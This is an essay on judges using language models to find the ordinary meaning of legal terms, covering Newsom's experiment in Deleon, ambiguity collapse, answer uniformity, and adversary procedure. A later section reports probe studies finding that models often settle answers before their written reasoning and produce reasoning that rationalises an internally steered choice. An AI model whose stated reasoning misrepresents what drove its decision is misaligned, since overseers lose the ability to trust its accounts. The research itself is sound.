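Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes in a convenience store and, when the cashier opened the register, pointed a gun at him. The cashier handed over the cash and $40 worth of stamps, and Deleon left. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record suggests that Deleon touched the cashier. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a robbery counts as more serious "if any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit it or escape. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier by pointing a gun at him.

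The panel upheld the longer sentence because the court had held since 1994 that a robber physically restrains people if he leaves them "no alternative but compliance", but all three judges thought the precedents were wrong. Judge Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrain" separately and concluded that the restraint has to act on the victim's body. By her count, at least five other federal appeals courts take a similarly narrow view, four share the Eleventh Circuit's broad one, and one weighs five factors.

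Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He therefore asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, always in a new chat, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" The answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found that all thirty shared a "common core" of tangible force applied through bodily contact or some device. This matched Rosenbaum's dictionary reading and his own assumption.

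### What thirty similar answers establish

Newsom reasoned that wildly different definitions across repetitions would be a reason to distrust the models, but he didn't get them. His experiment is decent evidence that the free versions of three companies' products had much the same default definition in August 2024.

The contrary precedent doesn't prove that definition wrong, because the older cases were not based on ordinary meaning alone. In 1994 the court relied on the guidelines' commentary, which defines physical restraint as forcible restraint "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". The court read "such as" to mean that other methods could count.

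The answers are less informative about the cashier because Newsom asked for a definition without mentioning the robbery. None of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example. In two of the cases where other courts took the broad view, robbers had blocked a victim's path or the doors.

Gemini's answers fit the narrow reading less well than Newsom suggests. All ten open with the same sentence, which requires only a restriction on someone's movement "by another person or object against their will". A cashier held at gunpoint fits that description well. Only the examples that follow, such as holding, tying and locking, suggest that contact or a barrier is needed. Newsom noticed that Gemini's answers were a little different and relied on those examples to treat them as consistent with the other models' answers. But the court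 decided in 1994 that examples do not limit a definition.

Newsom compares the small variations between a model's answers to those he would hear if he asked millions of Americans on the street. He reasons that they would also use different words, and that the common core of their answers would be the ordinary meaning. But those Americans might also disagree about the cashier, and differences in a model's phrasing wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

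### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that there would be a problem even if every model gave the same answer. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate interpretations, in a way that bypasses the deliberation and argument through which people usually settle such terms. The paper is conceptual. They give examples and classify possible harms, but leave it to others to measure how often those harms occur.

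Gur-Arieh and her co-authors use "ambiguity" to cover two kinds of uncertainty. In the strict sense, an ambiguous word has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word has one meaning with unclear limits, as there is no exact height at which a person becomes "tall". Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Someone who takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm, for example, must still decide how much distress is enough. The paper excludes words whose context leaves only one sensible meaning, so Newsom's bat in the attic would not count as ambiguous.

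A definition can help a judge more with ambiguity than with vagueness. "Landscaping" is ambiguous about whether it includes purely practical changes to a yard, and a good definition could at least list both possibilities. The word is also vague about how much a yard must change, so a judge can agree with every word of a definition and still not know whether a trampoline with a retaining wall counts.

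Gur-Arieh and colleagues use *Snell* as their legal case study. They argue that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" assumes that the word has one correct meaning and that a capable model can supply it. They doubt the first assumption, whereas most critics doubt the second. "Landscaping" might refer to improving how land looks, maintaining its natural features or altering the surroundings more generally. A judge would ordinarily compare these readings, choose one and give public reasons, and others could then criticise or appeal the decision. ChatGPT's answer presented one reading as fact and left out the others.

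This is a little unfair to Newsom. He had spent hours comparing definitions before he consulted a model, he published his doubts along with the answers, and the outcome of the case didn't depend on those answers. The paper also calls ChatGPT's answer "unqualified", although ChatGPT wrote only that a trampoline "can be considered" part of landscaping. The worry applies better to a busy judge or insurance adjuster who asks a model once and checks nothing else.

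In Newsom's later transcripts, five of Claude's ten answers on "physically restrained" included a warning that the interpretation might vary slightly with context, and nine of Gemini's ten ended with an offer to say more about the legal side or a specific context, but none set out a competing reading. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors criticize such closing offers because they think the offers encourage users to depend on the system's initiative.

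Researchers trace ambiguity collapse to several pressures. Training penalises hedging, so models learn to sound decisive. Companies build models into systems that accept only a label, such as whether a post is hate speech. Chat windows encourage a single question and a single answer. Prompts also omit details, which the model fills in with whatever is conventional in its training data. If someone requests a picture of a woman in a kitchen, for instance, the model chooses her age, her race and the style of the kitchen.

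They propose remedies that follow from these causes. Developers could reward a model for setting out several readings or asking which one the user means. A chat window could show candidate readings side by side, with a control for switching between a best guess and the alternatives. They also describe a content moderation process that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and refers the case to people if the verdicts conflict.

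A court could copy that process to catch close cases in which rewording changes the verdict, but it would miss a default reading so strong that rewording doesn't change it. A judge would also be least likely to suspect another reading in those cases. Relying on agreement between models has the same drawback. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors discuss an experiment in which a panel of models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as "humanity's benefit". They take the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people would differ too, and suggest that unanimity might have been more troubling because it would have hidden that difference.

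### How similar the answers are

The best-known measurements of this uniformity come from open-ended requests outside the law. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues took 100 real user requests with no single right answer and gave each to 25 models, 50 times per model, at a temperature of 1. They then used embeddings to score how similar the answers were, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

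When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same self-help motto, word for word. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

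Schaeffer and colleagues object that these scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang's team compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer's team measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, with between 20% and 32% above 0.8. In the original data, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so the objection explains only some of the uniformity.

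They also had a model read 750 new metaphors about time, from 15 models, and label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest were spread over many less common images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. About one answer in six offered several metaphors to choose from, much as Gur-Arieh and her co-authors would like, and most of these came from five of the models. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river.

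Models could produce some of the alternatives, and did so more often when the request was reworded. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, reduced this to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the labelling model could classify fewer of the answers.

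Schaeffer and colleagues had no reliable human answers for comparison, but a workshop paper from October 2026 includes them. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 requests in 13 languages, again 50 times each. Volunteers had already answered the same requests for a public dataset, usually about three people per request.

| Answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
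|---|---|
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

By these figures, switching to another model recovers about half of the variety lost by asking the same one again. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, because a person asked the same question 50 times would remember the earlier times. The result of this comparison held in all 13 languages except Basque. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues checked that length did not explain the repetition within each model, but did not report the same check for the similarity between models.

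The survey of what is reasonable by Patel and colleagues is closer to law than the work on advertising copy and metaphors. It put each question to 26 models 20 times, but it pools the answers, so it can't separate similarity between runs of one model from similarity between models. The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 25 questions, and on most of those the models' answers were more tightly bunched. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. At least half of the models' answers put a fair price for a permit to demonstrate in a park at exactly $50, while people's answers typically lay $75 from their own midpoint.

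Patel's team describe this as treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. There were exceptions, such as the question of how long the government may hold an immigrant before deportation, on which the models disagreed with one another far more than people did.

Agreement between models would worry a court less if people gave the same answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of how strongly people from different cultures express emotions, found an average correlation of 0.72 between models' ratings but only 0.47 between models' ratings and people's. Models that ruled on split appeals also agreed with one another much more than with the courts. Emotional norms are a different subject from legal language, but both results make agreement between models weaker evidence that people agree.

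### Whether models have a default method

A judge who interprets a rule by its text may reach a different result from one who interprets it by its purpose. If models had a settled preference for one of these methods, it would bias how they interpret many words.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that models have no single preference among possible readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers had five models judge whether conduct complied with 56 rules. They told the models to read each rule narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose, and in a third condition gave no instruction. For scenarios where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the models gave without instruction. Most models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but towards the narrow one for some rules.

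*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports the opposite result. The models it tested considered both a rule's text and its purpose when deciding whether someone had broken it, and on the original set of stories they favoured text, which the researchers had not expected. Changing the background instructions or the labels on the rating scale altered the answers somewhat, but text and purpose both still influenced them. The two studies used different rules and models, which may be enough to explain why their results differ. A court that wants to know whether a model favours text or purpose would have to test that model on rules like the one in dispute.

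In a larger study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested a different question, whether current models could recognise a judge's philosophy and use it to predict the judge's votes. They chose 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. Three legally trained readers labelled every opinion on fourteen questions, including whether it relied more on text or on purpose. On that question and four others, the models agreed with individual readers 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% agreement among the readers.

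Models can therefore identify textualism in someone else's opinion about as consistently as trained people can, but a court can't infer from this which method the models follow themselves. The labelling exercise also complicates the idea of ambiguity collapse, because models can register uncertainty, at least when the form of the question allows it. They could answer "hard to say", and they did so more often on the questions that divided the human readers. When most of the models differed from a reader, it was usually because they had declined to choose a side.

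For the predictions, Zheng and colleagues first gave ten models the facts and the legal question without describing a judge. The models' answers matched the Court's decision 91% of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched it 57% of the time. The researchers attribute the models' accuracy mostly to recall, since the decisions are public and well known. These answers are defaults because the models give them without being told how to approach the question.

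They then supplied a profile of a justice's philosophy, without the name, and asked how that justice had answered. For justices who had dissented, the share of correct predictions rose from 9% to 41%. In about 59% of these predictions, the models still gave the Court's answer for a justice who had rejected it. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 57% of the dissents right, and the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models got 20%. The profiles may explain part of the shortfall, because fourteen averages can't capture everything that leads a justice to dissent.

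### The defence of the dominant reading

A defender of these models can argue that the ordinary meaning doctrine requires settling on the dominant reading. Under that doctrine, words mean what people usually understand them to mean, and someone with an unusual understanding can't expect the law to follow it. A court also has to rule for one side. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors accept that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful. Schaeffer's team similarly point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that keep choosing it may be reflecting people faithfully.

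The defence works well when readers largely agree. If 95 readers out of 100 understand a clause the same way, a model that always gives their reading does little harm by leaving out how the other five understand it.

Suppose instead that an insurer relies on an exclusion, and 55 readers think it applies to the loss while 45 think it does not. Under the majority's reading, the insurer doesn't have to pay. But courts in Colorado, for example, resolve ambiguous terms in favour of the policyholder, and a clause that divides readers almost evenly may well be ambiguous. If the court finds that it is, the policyholder wins on the minority's reading, and the model would have predicted the wrong winner even though it correctly identified the majority's reading.

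No rule sets how common a minority reading must be before a term becomes ambiguous, so a judge needs some idea of how common it is. Thirty similar answers from a model can't provide that, because preference training and a low temperature can both turn a slim majority into near-unanimity. A 55–45 split may then produce the same run of matching answers as a 95–5 split.

The defender could propose asking the model a different question, such as what share of readers would take the clause each way. Models came much closer to the survey results on "vehicle" when researchers asked them to predict other people's answers, and Zheng's results suggest that models can recognise a contested question. The proposal is sensible, but by making it the defender concedes that a court needs more than the dominant reading.

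A model may also omit a word's less common senses. One of the dictionary definitions of "restrain" that Rosenbaum quotes is "to deprive of liberty", which fits a cashier who dares not move. She thought that "physically" ruled this sense out, and she may be right. Because the dictionary lists it with the others, a reader of her opinion can see what she rejected and disagree. If a model gives a judge only the dominant sense, the judge may never learn that there was another to consider.

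A reading that every living speaker shares can still be wrong for an old statute. Schneider and Anastasopoulos note that a court may look for the meaning the public would give a law today or the meaning it had when it was enacted. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "contracts of employment" in an arbitration statute from 1925. The phrase now suggests employees rather than independent contractors. The Court found that in 1925 it usually meant any agreement to perform work, so a truck driver whose company classed him as a contractor could stay out of arbitration. A judge can add a date to the prompt, as Engel and McAdams did when they asked about "vehicle" in the 1950s, but nobody can survey the speakers of 1925 to check the model's answer.

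## Premature closure in judges and the case for hearing both sides

Judges can also settle on one reading while others are still open. Premature closure means reaching a conclusion before hearing the evidence and arguments. American lawyers have long cited this danger as a reason for adversary presentation, in which each side argues its own case before a neutral decision-maker.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and the lawyer John Randall gave the best-known version of the argument in 1958. They chaired a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, and the conference's report on professional responsibility explained why lawyers should take sides. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, quotes the central passage and defends it.

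Fuller and Randall consider a judge who has no advocates and must run the inquiry herself. She needs a tentative theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. Early on, "a familiar pattern will seem to emerge from the evidence", and she gives the case the usual label for that pattern without waiting for more proof. They argue that this needn't come from impatience, prejudice or laziness, since she is often only trying to bring some order to the hearing. But she then holds on to the label and pays less attention to whatever conflicts with it.

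When a lawyer on each side argues for a different classification of the case, the judge does not need a theory of her own. She can leave the classification open while she explores what is peculiar about the case. Fuller and Randall conclude that adversary presentation "seems the only effective means" of combating the natural tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar".

The trampoline in *Snell* shows how this might work when the dispute is about a word. A judge working alone might have looked at the photographs, classified the trampoline as "play equipment" and treated the retaining wall and wooden cap as details, whereas a lawyer for the policyholder would have good reason to start with the wall.

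"Only effective" is a strong claim, and the passage supports it by describing how judges think, not with data. Freedman believes that the overwhelming majority of American lawyers and judges agree with the claim, based on intuition and practical experience, but few of them have practised under any other system.

### Judges who question the witnesses themselves

In much of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, explains that these judges read the case file before the trial because nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of what the witness knows. They inevitably form tentative hypotheses, which influence their questions and may make them more receptive to answers that fit. A judge who only listens can practise "the art of suspended judgment" for much longer. Damaska agrees with Fuller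 and Randall about this danger, but adds that continental judges usually know about it, which reduces it somewhat.

Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, was harsher. Freedman quotes him as writing that someone who opens a file containing only a police report and the prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial", because the magistrate's job is then to verify a hypothesis of guilt. This is one clerk's experience, and a police file is an unusually one-sided starting point.

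Advocates cause distortions of their own. Damaska points out that they omit information that doesn't help their side, and that a witness who rehearses with a lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to want. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* describes two student experiments that support him. The witnesses, 52 in one experiment and 51 in the other, watched a film of a fight, and then a student playing a lawyer interviewed each one. At a mock trial a week later, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client.

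*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes experiments by Simon and colleagues in which merely assigning people a role biased their judgment and made them want their side to win. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that an adversarial role also distorts legal professionals' beliefs and their interpretation of evidence. A judge therefore can't assume that an advocate's confidence is good evidence of a strong case.

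The two legal traditions disagree mainly about who should question the witnesses. Disputes about the meaning of a word usually depend less on witnesses' memories, so the traditions are closer on these disputes than the debate suggests. According to Damaska, continental trials also end with each side giving a one-sided account of the evidence and the law.

### Argument as a way of taking part

Fuller also had a reason for hearing both sides that doesn't depend on avoiding mistakes. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) argues that a court's defining feature is the assurance that the people affected can present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair may be perfectly impartial but doesn't have to listen to arguments about the cattle. Fuller developed the two arguments at about the same time, because although the essay came out twenty years after the report,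 he circulated its first version at Harvard in 1957.

A voter takes part in an election by voting, and a trader takes part in a contract by agreeing to it, and neither has to justify the choice on general grounds. A litigant can take part only by arguing, and Fuller reasons that the argument becomes a farce if the decision makes no pretence of being rational. On this view, a court that found the right meaning of "landscaping" without hearing Snell would still have wronged him. Experiments on accuracy can't settle whether this view is right.

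Fuller also thought that some problems were unsuitable for argument between parties. His example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so every choice changes the others, and the museums have no clear issue to argue about. He called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in the others.

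Whether a policy covers a trampoline is a much better subject for argument, because each side can defend one answer. But Fuller found polycentric elements in almost every case, partly because a decision may become an awkward precedent. A ruling on "landscaping" could affect many other policyholders whose contracts use the word but who are not in court to argue.

### Fifty facts about a tavern fight

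John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim about early judgment in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). College students acted as judges in the case of a man who was assaulted in a tavern and fought back. They had to decide whether he had used more force than he thought necessary, or more than a reasonable person would have thought necessary.

The researchers first led half the students to expect guilt. According to Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) review of the team's book, *Procedural Justice*, these students heard a series of other cases, most of which involved unlawful actions. The other students received no such preparation.

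All of them then heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting the force was justified and 25 suggesting it was not. In the adversary version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read the damaging facts, while another sat at a table marked "defense" and read the favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all 50, still sorted into the two groups. The order of the groups also varied.

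The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of students with no prior expectation. Among students who expected guilt, significantly more convicted when one person presented everything. A significant difference here is one that chance alone would seldom produce, and it need not be large.

The gap was widest partway through, when students who expected guilt had heard only the damaging facts. By then, those in the adversary version had presumably heard the prosecutor but not the defence, so the defence's arguments can't be why they resisted better. They may have been waiting for the other side, as Fuller and Randall would predict. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that people discount what partisans say because they expect them to be biased, but trust a single presenter to be balanced. If so, part of the benefit comes from knowing that the speaker has taken a side.

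Damaska accepted the findings but denied that the experiment had compared two ways of presenting evidence. The researchers gave the students facts to treat as true, so the students only had to decide whether those facts amounted to lawful self-defence, not work out what had happened. He thought this resembled listening to closing arguments. There was also no correct verdict to compare theirs with, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. And a judge who sits and listens to one presenter is a poor model of a continental judge, who investigates actively.

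He also noted that cases rarely have exactly 25 facts on each side, and compared the students to the donkey that stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push to move. He thought the experiment supported a narrower conclusion, that in close cases two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does.

That narrower conclusion suits disputes over ordinary meaning fairly well. The parties in *Snell* could agree on what Snell had built and still disagree about whether to call it landscaping, and the students also had to classify agreed facts. But Damaska's point about correct verdicts applies even more strongly to the meaning of words. He proposed a better experiment in which people would act out a crime on film so that researchers could compare a judge's findings with the film, but researchers have no comparable record for checking what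 "landscaping" means.

Diamond and Zeisel admired the team's careful controls but doubted that college students could represent adults generally. They also thought that the "inquisitorial" procedures in the book were sometimes parodies. In real European courts, lawyers for both sides suggest evidence, ask further questions after the judge has finished and argue against each other, while a strong American judge may take control of the proceedings. The best arrangement might lie somewhere between the adversarial and inquisitorial systems.

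The team repeated some of its work abroad, and students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary procedure when they could choose. The result impressed Diamond and Zeisel. It is good evidence that people find the procedure fair, which would matter to Fuller, but it is not good evidence that the procedure makes judges less likely to decide too early.

Freedman, who defends adversary presentation, wrote that the criticisms of the 1972 experiment "destroy the usefulness of the study" but do not refute Fuller. That seems too severe, since Damaska himself called the research very useful, and his objections limit what it shows more than they undermine it.

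### How quickly judges and jurors decide

Research on sitting judges supports Fuller and Randall's premise that judges rely on quick impressions. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges a test of three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

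Only 15% of the judges solved all three puzzles, and 31% got all three wrong, according to ABA Journal's *Judges They're Just Like Us*. The judges did worse than Harvard students but better than University of Michigan students. The puzzles show how often judges accept a first answer when nobody challenges it. In a case, however, a judge has much more time, and lawyers on both sides can point out her mistakes.

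Guthrie and colleagues describe people's automatic judgments as surprisingly accurate, although they can lead to errors. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed many experiments and field studies and concluded that judges rely heavily on intuitive reasoning, which makes them vulnerable to error. If early labels are usually correct, keeping every case open until the end takes time and often changes nothing. Doing so is most useful in unusual cases that look familiar.

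Fuller and Randall also claim that an early label changes how people treat later evidence, which is better supported by evidence from jurors than from judges. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave 126 students a mock civil trial and 122 a mock criminal one, each with background, opening arguments and witness statements. After each piece of evidence, they recorded which party it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win. A second experiment used 148 people from real jury pools, Newswise reports.

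Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that the students' tentative leanings affected how they viewed new evidence. They had all first watched a 20-minute official video warning jurors not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions", but neither the warning nor the opening arguments prevented the distortion. This is a problem for the claim that adversary presentation keeps a case open, though adversary presentation may still reduce the effect.

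### What the argument assumes

Hearing both sides can correct premature closure only if the judge's early view is provisional, argument can shift it, the advocates find things the judge would have missed, and another judge might have started from a different view. Fuller and Randall were writing about people, and whether these assumptions hold for a language model is a separate question.

Corbin warned that judges can be too sure of an early view. A judge who thinks everyone reads a clause as she does has little reason to doubt her reading. Damaska explains that in Continental law, a judge may hear a case after studying the file and forming a theory, but the parties may have grounds to remove her if her mind is closed.

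In the tavern experiment, students who expected guilt convicted less often when they heard two presenters, which is some evidence that argument can shift a view. The side that spoke last also had more influence. This shows that the students were still open to persuasion, but a side should not win because it spoke last.

If argument helps, a judge might try supplying both sides herself. Zenker et al. (2016) tested this by asking Swedish judges to give reasons for and against a conclusion when assessing how far a witness's previous conviction affected his credibility. This reduced bias slightly among professional judges but had a negative effect among 372 lay judges, who are ordinary citizens serving on Swedish courts. Thinking of counterarguments is evidently a weak remedy. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, note that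 researchers have done little to identify and test debiasing techniques in law.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether advocates find more facts than neutral investigators. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case about a fight. The students bought facts with points, which they believed would affect their pay. Some worked for a client, while others had to help the judge reach a fair decision.

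The partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when the early facts went against them. When just a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans facing another partisan bought 27.5 facts on average, while neutral students facing another neutral student bought 19. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they bought. Each pair then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

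| Who presented the facts | Facts found split 50–50 | Facts found split 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral student | 60–40 for the partisan's side | about 33–67 if the partisan had the weaker side, 12–88 if the stronger |

Two partisans made the weaker side look stronger than it was on the facts they had found. This helps if the early facts were unrepresentative, but it misleads the judge if they were representative. A single partisan tilted even a balanced case, which is a good reason to hear both sides or neither. The pairs did not differ reliably in how many separate facts they gave the judge, so the advocates changed the balance of the information more than the amount.

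Freedman treats it as a finding that neutral investigators stop investigating once they feel confident, but Lind and colleagues offered this only as an explanation for their figures. Diamond and Zeisel add that a real lawyer, who has many cases, might respond to unfavorable early facts by settling and spending the time on a case she can win.

The remaining assumption is that another judge might have started with a different reading, which is easy to support for disputed words. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about the meaning of "physically restrained" long before *Deleon*. A judge's first label depends on the patterns she knows, and other judges have had different experiences. Appeals and multi-judge panels make use of this variety.

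Suppose that 60 judges out of 100 would first lean towards one reading and 40 towards the other. A panel of three, drawn at random, will include both leanings with probability

1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³ = 0.72

If 90 out of 100 judges share the same first leaning, the probability that a three-judge panel starts out divided falls to 0.27. Most panels will then start out unanimous, and the less familiar reading may be considered only if an advocate argues for it.

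## Whether a model's default reading is premature closure

Fuller and Randall worried about a judge who starts a case undecided, sees a familiar pattern in the early evidence and stops looking. If a language model reaches its default reading in the same way, a court can use the same remedy: postpone the decision and hear both sides. But if the default is a trained prior, the model has it before the case begins, and a hearing may change one answer without changing the model's tendency to favor that reading.

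| | Premature closure | Trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| When the leaning forms | While the model works through the case | Before the model sees the case |
| What fresh runs have in common | Little, if different things come up first | The same leaning, with the same probability |
| What delay and argument do | Weaken the leaning | Change some answers but leave the leaning in place |
| What happens in the next case | The question is open again | The leaning returns |

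The last row follows from how models work. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so an argument that changes its answer in one chat doesn't affect the next unless the service carries text over.

There is also good evidence that models lean toward a reading before they see the case. Arbel and Hoffman's models guessed most hidden terms without seeing the contract, and some of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same verdict in every insurance scenario. A hasty reading of the evidence can't explain a leaning that appears without any evidence or stays the same whatever the evidence is.

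Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got contradictory answers to identical questions. This is compatible with a trained prior, because the probability of each reading stays the same even when the answers differ.

None of this rules out premature closure while a model works on a case. Its leaning toward one reading might grow stronger as it writes, and opposing arguments might weaken that leaning.

### Whether the conclusion comes before the reasoning

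Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they appear to suspend judgment until the end. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the final answer from the language model's internal activity at a chosen moment. They often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

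Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they began to reason. On three tasks, including spotting anachronisms and judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

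Cox and colleagues then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time, so the models mostly didn't need their written reasoning to reach it. But when misleading reasoning was substituted on the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore treat whether an answer forms early and whether it can still be overridden as separate questions. Fuller and Randall's complaint requires both an early label and resistance to whatever conflicts with it, and these models showed the early label but little resistance.

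Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose whether to call an outside tool to carry out a request. Their probes for this choice scored above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. The team then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite choice. This succeeded in up to 79% of examples, depending on the model, the test and the strength of the push.

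The written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. A judge who read only that reasoning would not learn what had caused the decision.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well probes could predict a model's final answer with how well another model could infer it from the reasoning written so far. It tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On harder, graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probes and from the text improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which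 suggests that the reasoning helped determine the answer. The models reconsidered in writing almost only in responses where the probes also recorded a large shift.

A decision can also become readable only very late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes on models that choose whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, no better than predictions from the text alone. At the end, they scored 0.976.

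Probes can also mislead because, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, they may detect the word a model is about to write instead of a settled conclusion. They tested a small Qwen model just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the eventual answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. Han and colleagues found the reverse with a different model, task and type of probe, and could not determine why. The warning applies less to probes that read a model before it starts reasoning, because the model isn't about to name an answer then.

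None of these teams tested legal interpretation. "Is a trampoline landscaping?" is short and a model can answer it at once, so it may be closer to the recall questions than to the science problems. Even so, an early answer wouldn't show whether the model had the leaning before it read the prompt or formed it while reading, because the model processes the whole prompt, including the facts, before it starts reasoning.

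The results undermine the idea that writing at length keeps a question open. Longer reasoning is the closest a model comes to delaying a decision, and in legal tests it has not made models less likely to settle on their defaults. When Suttle and Lillis gave leading models split appeals without any arguments, the models repeated their usual answers slightly more often when they had more room to reason. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal without giving reasons, and its decisions followed much the same pattern as when it gave them.

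### What opposing arguments change

Hearing both sides is the other half of the remedy. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having four models write 1,200 arguments for the two sides in their 15 appeals. They then gave the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party to 20 judges, which were models at various reasoning settings. The opposing arguments always came from two different models, and neither model saw the other's argument, so neither side could reply.

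Each advocate argued for either party at random. If the quality of argument made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The result is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when the same one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, it was between 0.095 and 0.13. When the gap between advocates was widest, the stronger one won 63% to 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

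Argument therefore changes some results, as it should if the models are open to persuasion. But each of those three leading models still favoured one party significantly more often in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of who had written the arguments. A trained prior would produce this pattern, but so would one party having the better claim. Split appeals have no agreed correct answer that could distinguish between the two explanations.

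Low persuadability doesn't always mean a model has a firm view. GPT-5-nano, a small model, seemed the hardest to sway when it had minimal time to reason. But its decisions often depended on the order of the parties, and when given only an argument against its earlier answer, it switched 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and was choosing partly at random. A court that tested only whether skilled advocates could sway a model might mistake such behavior for independence.

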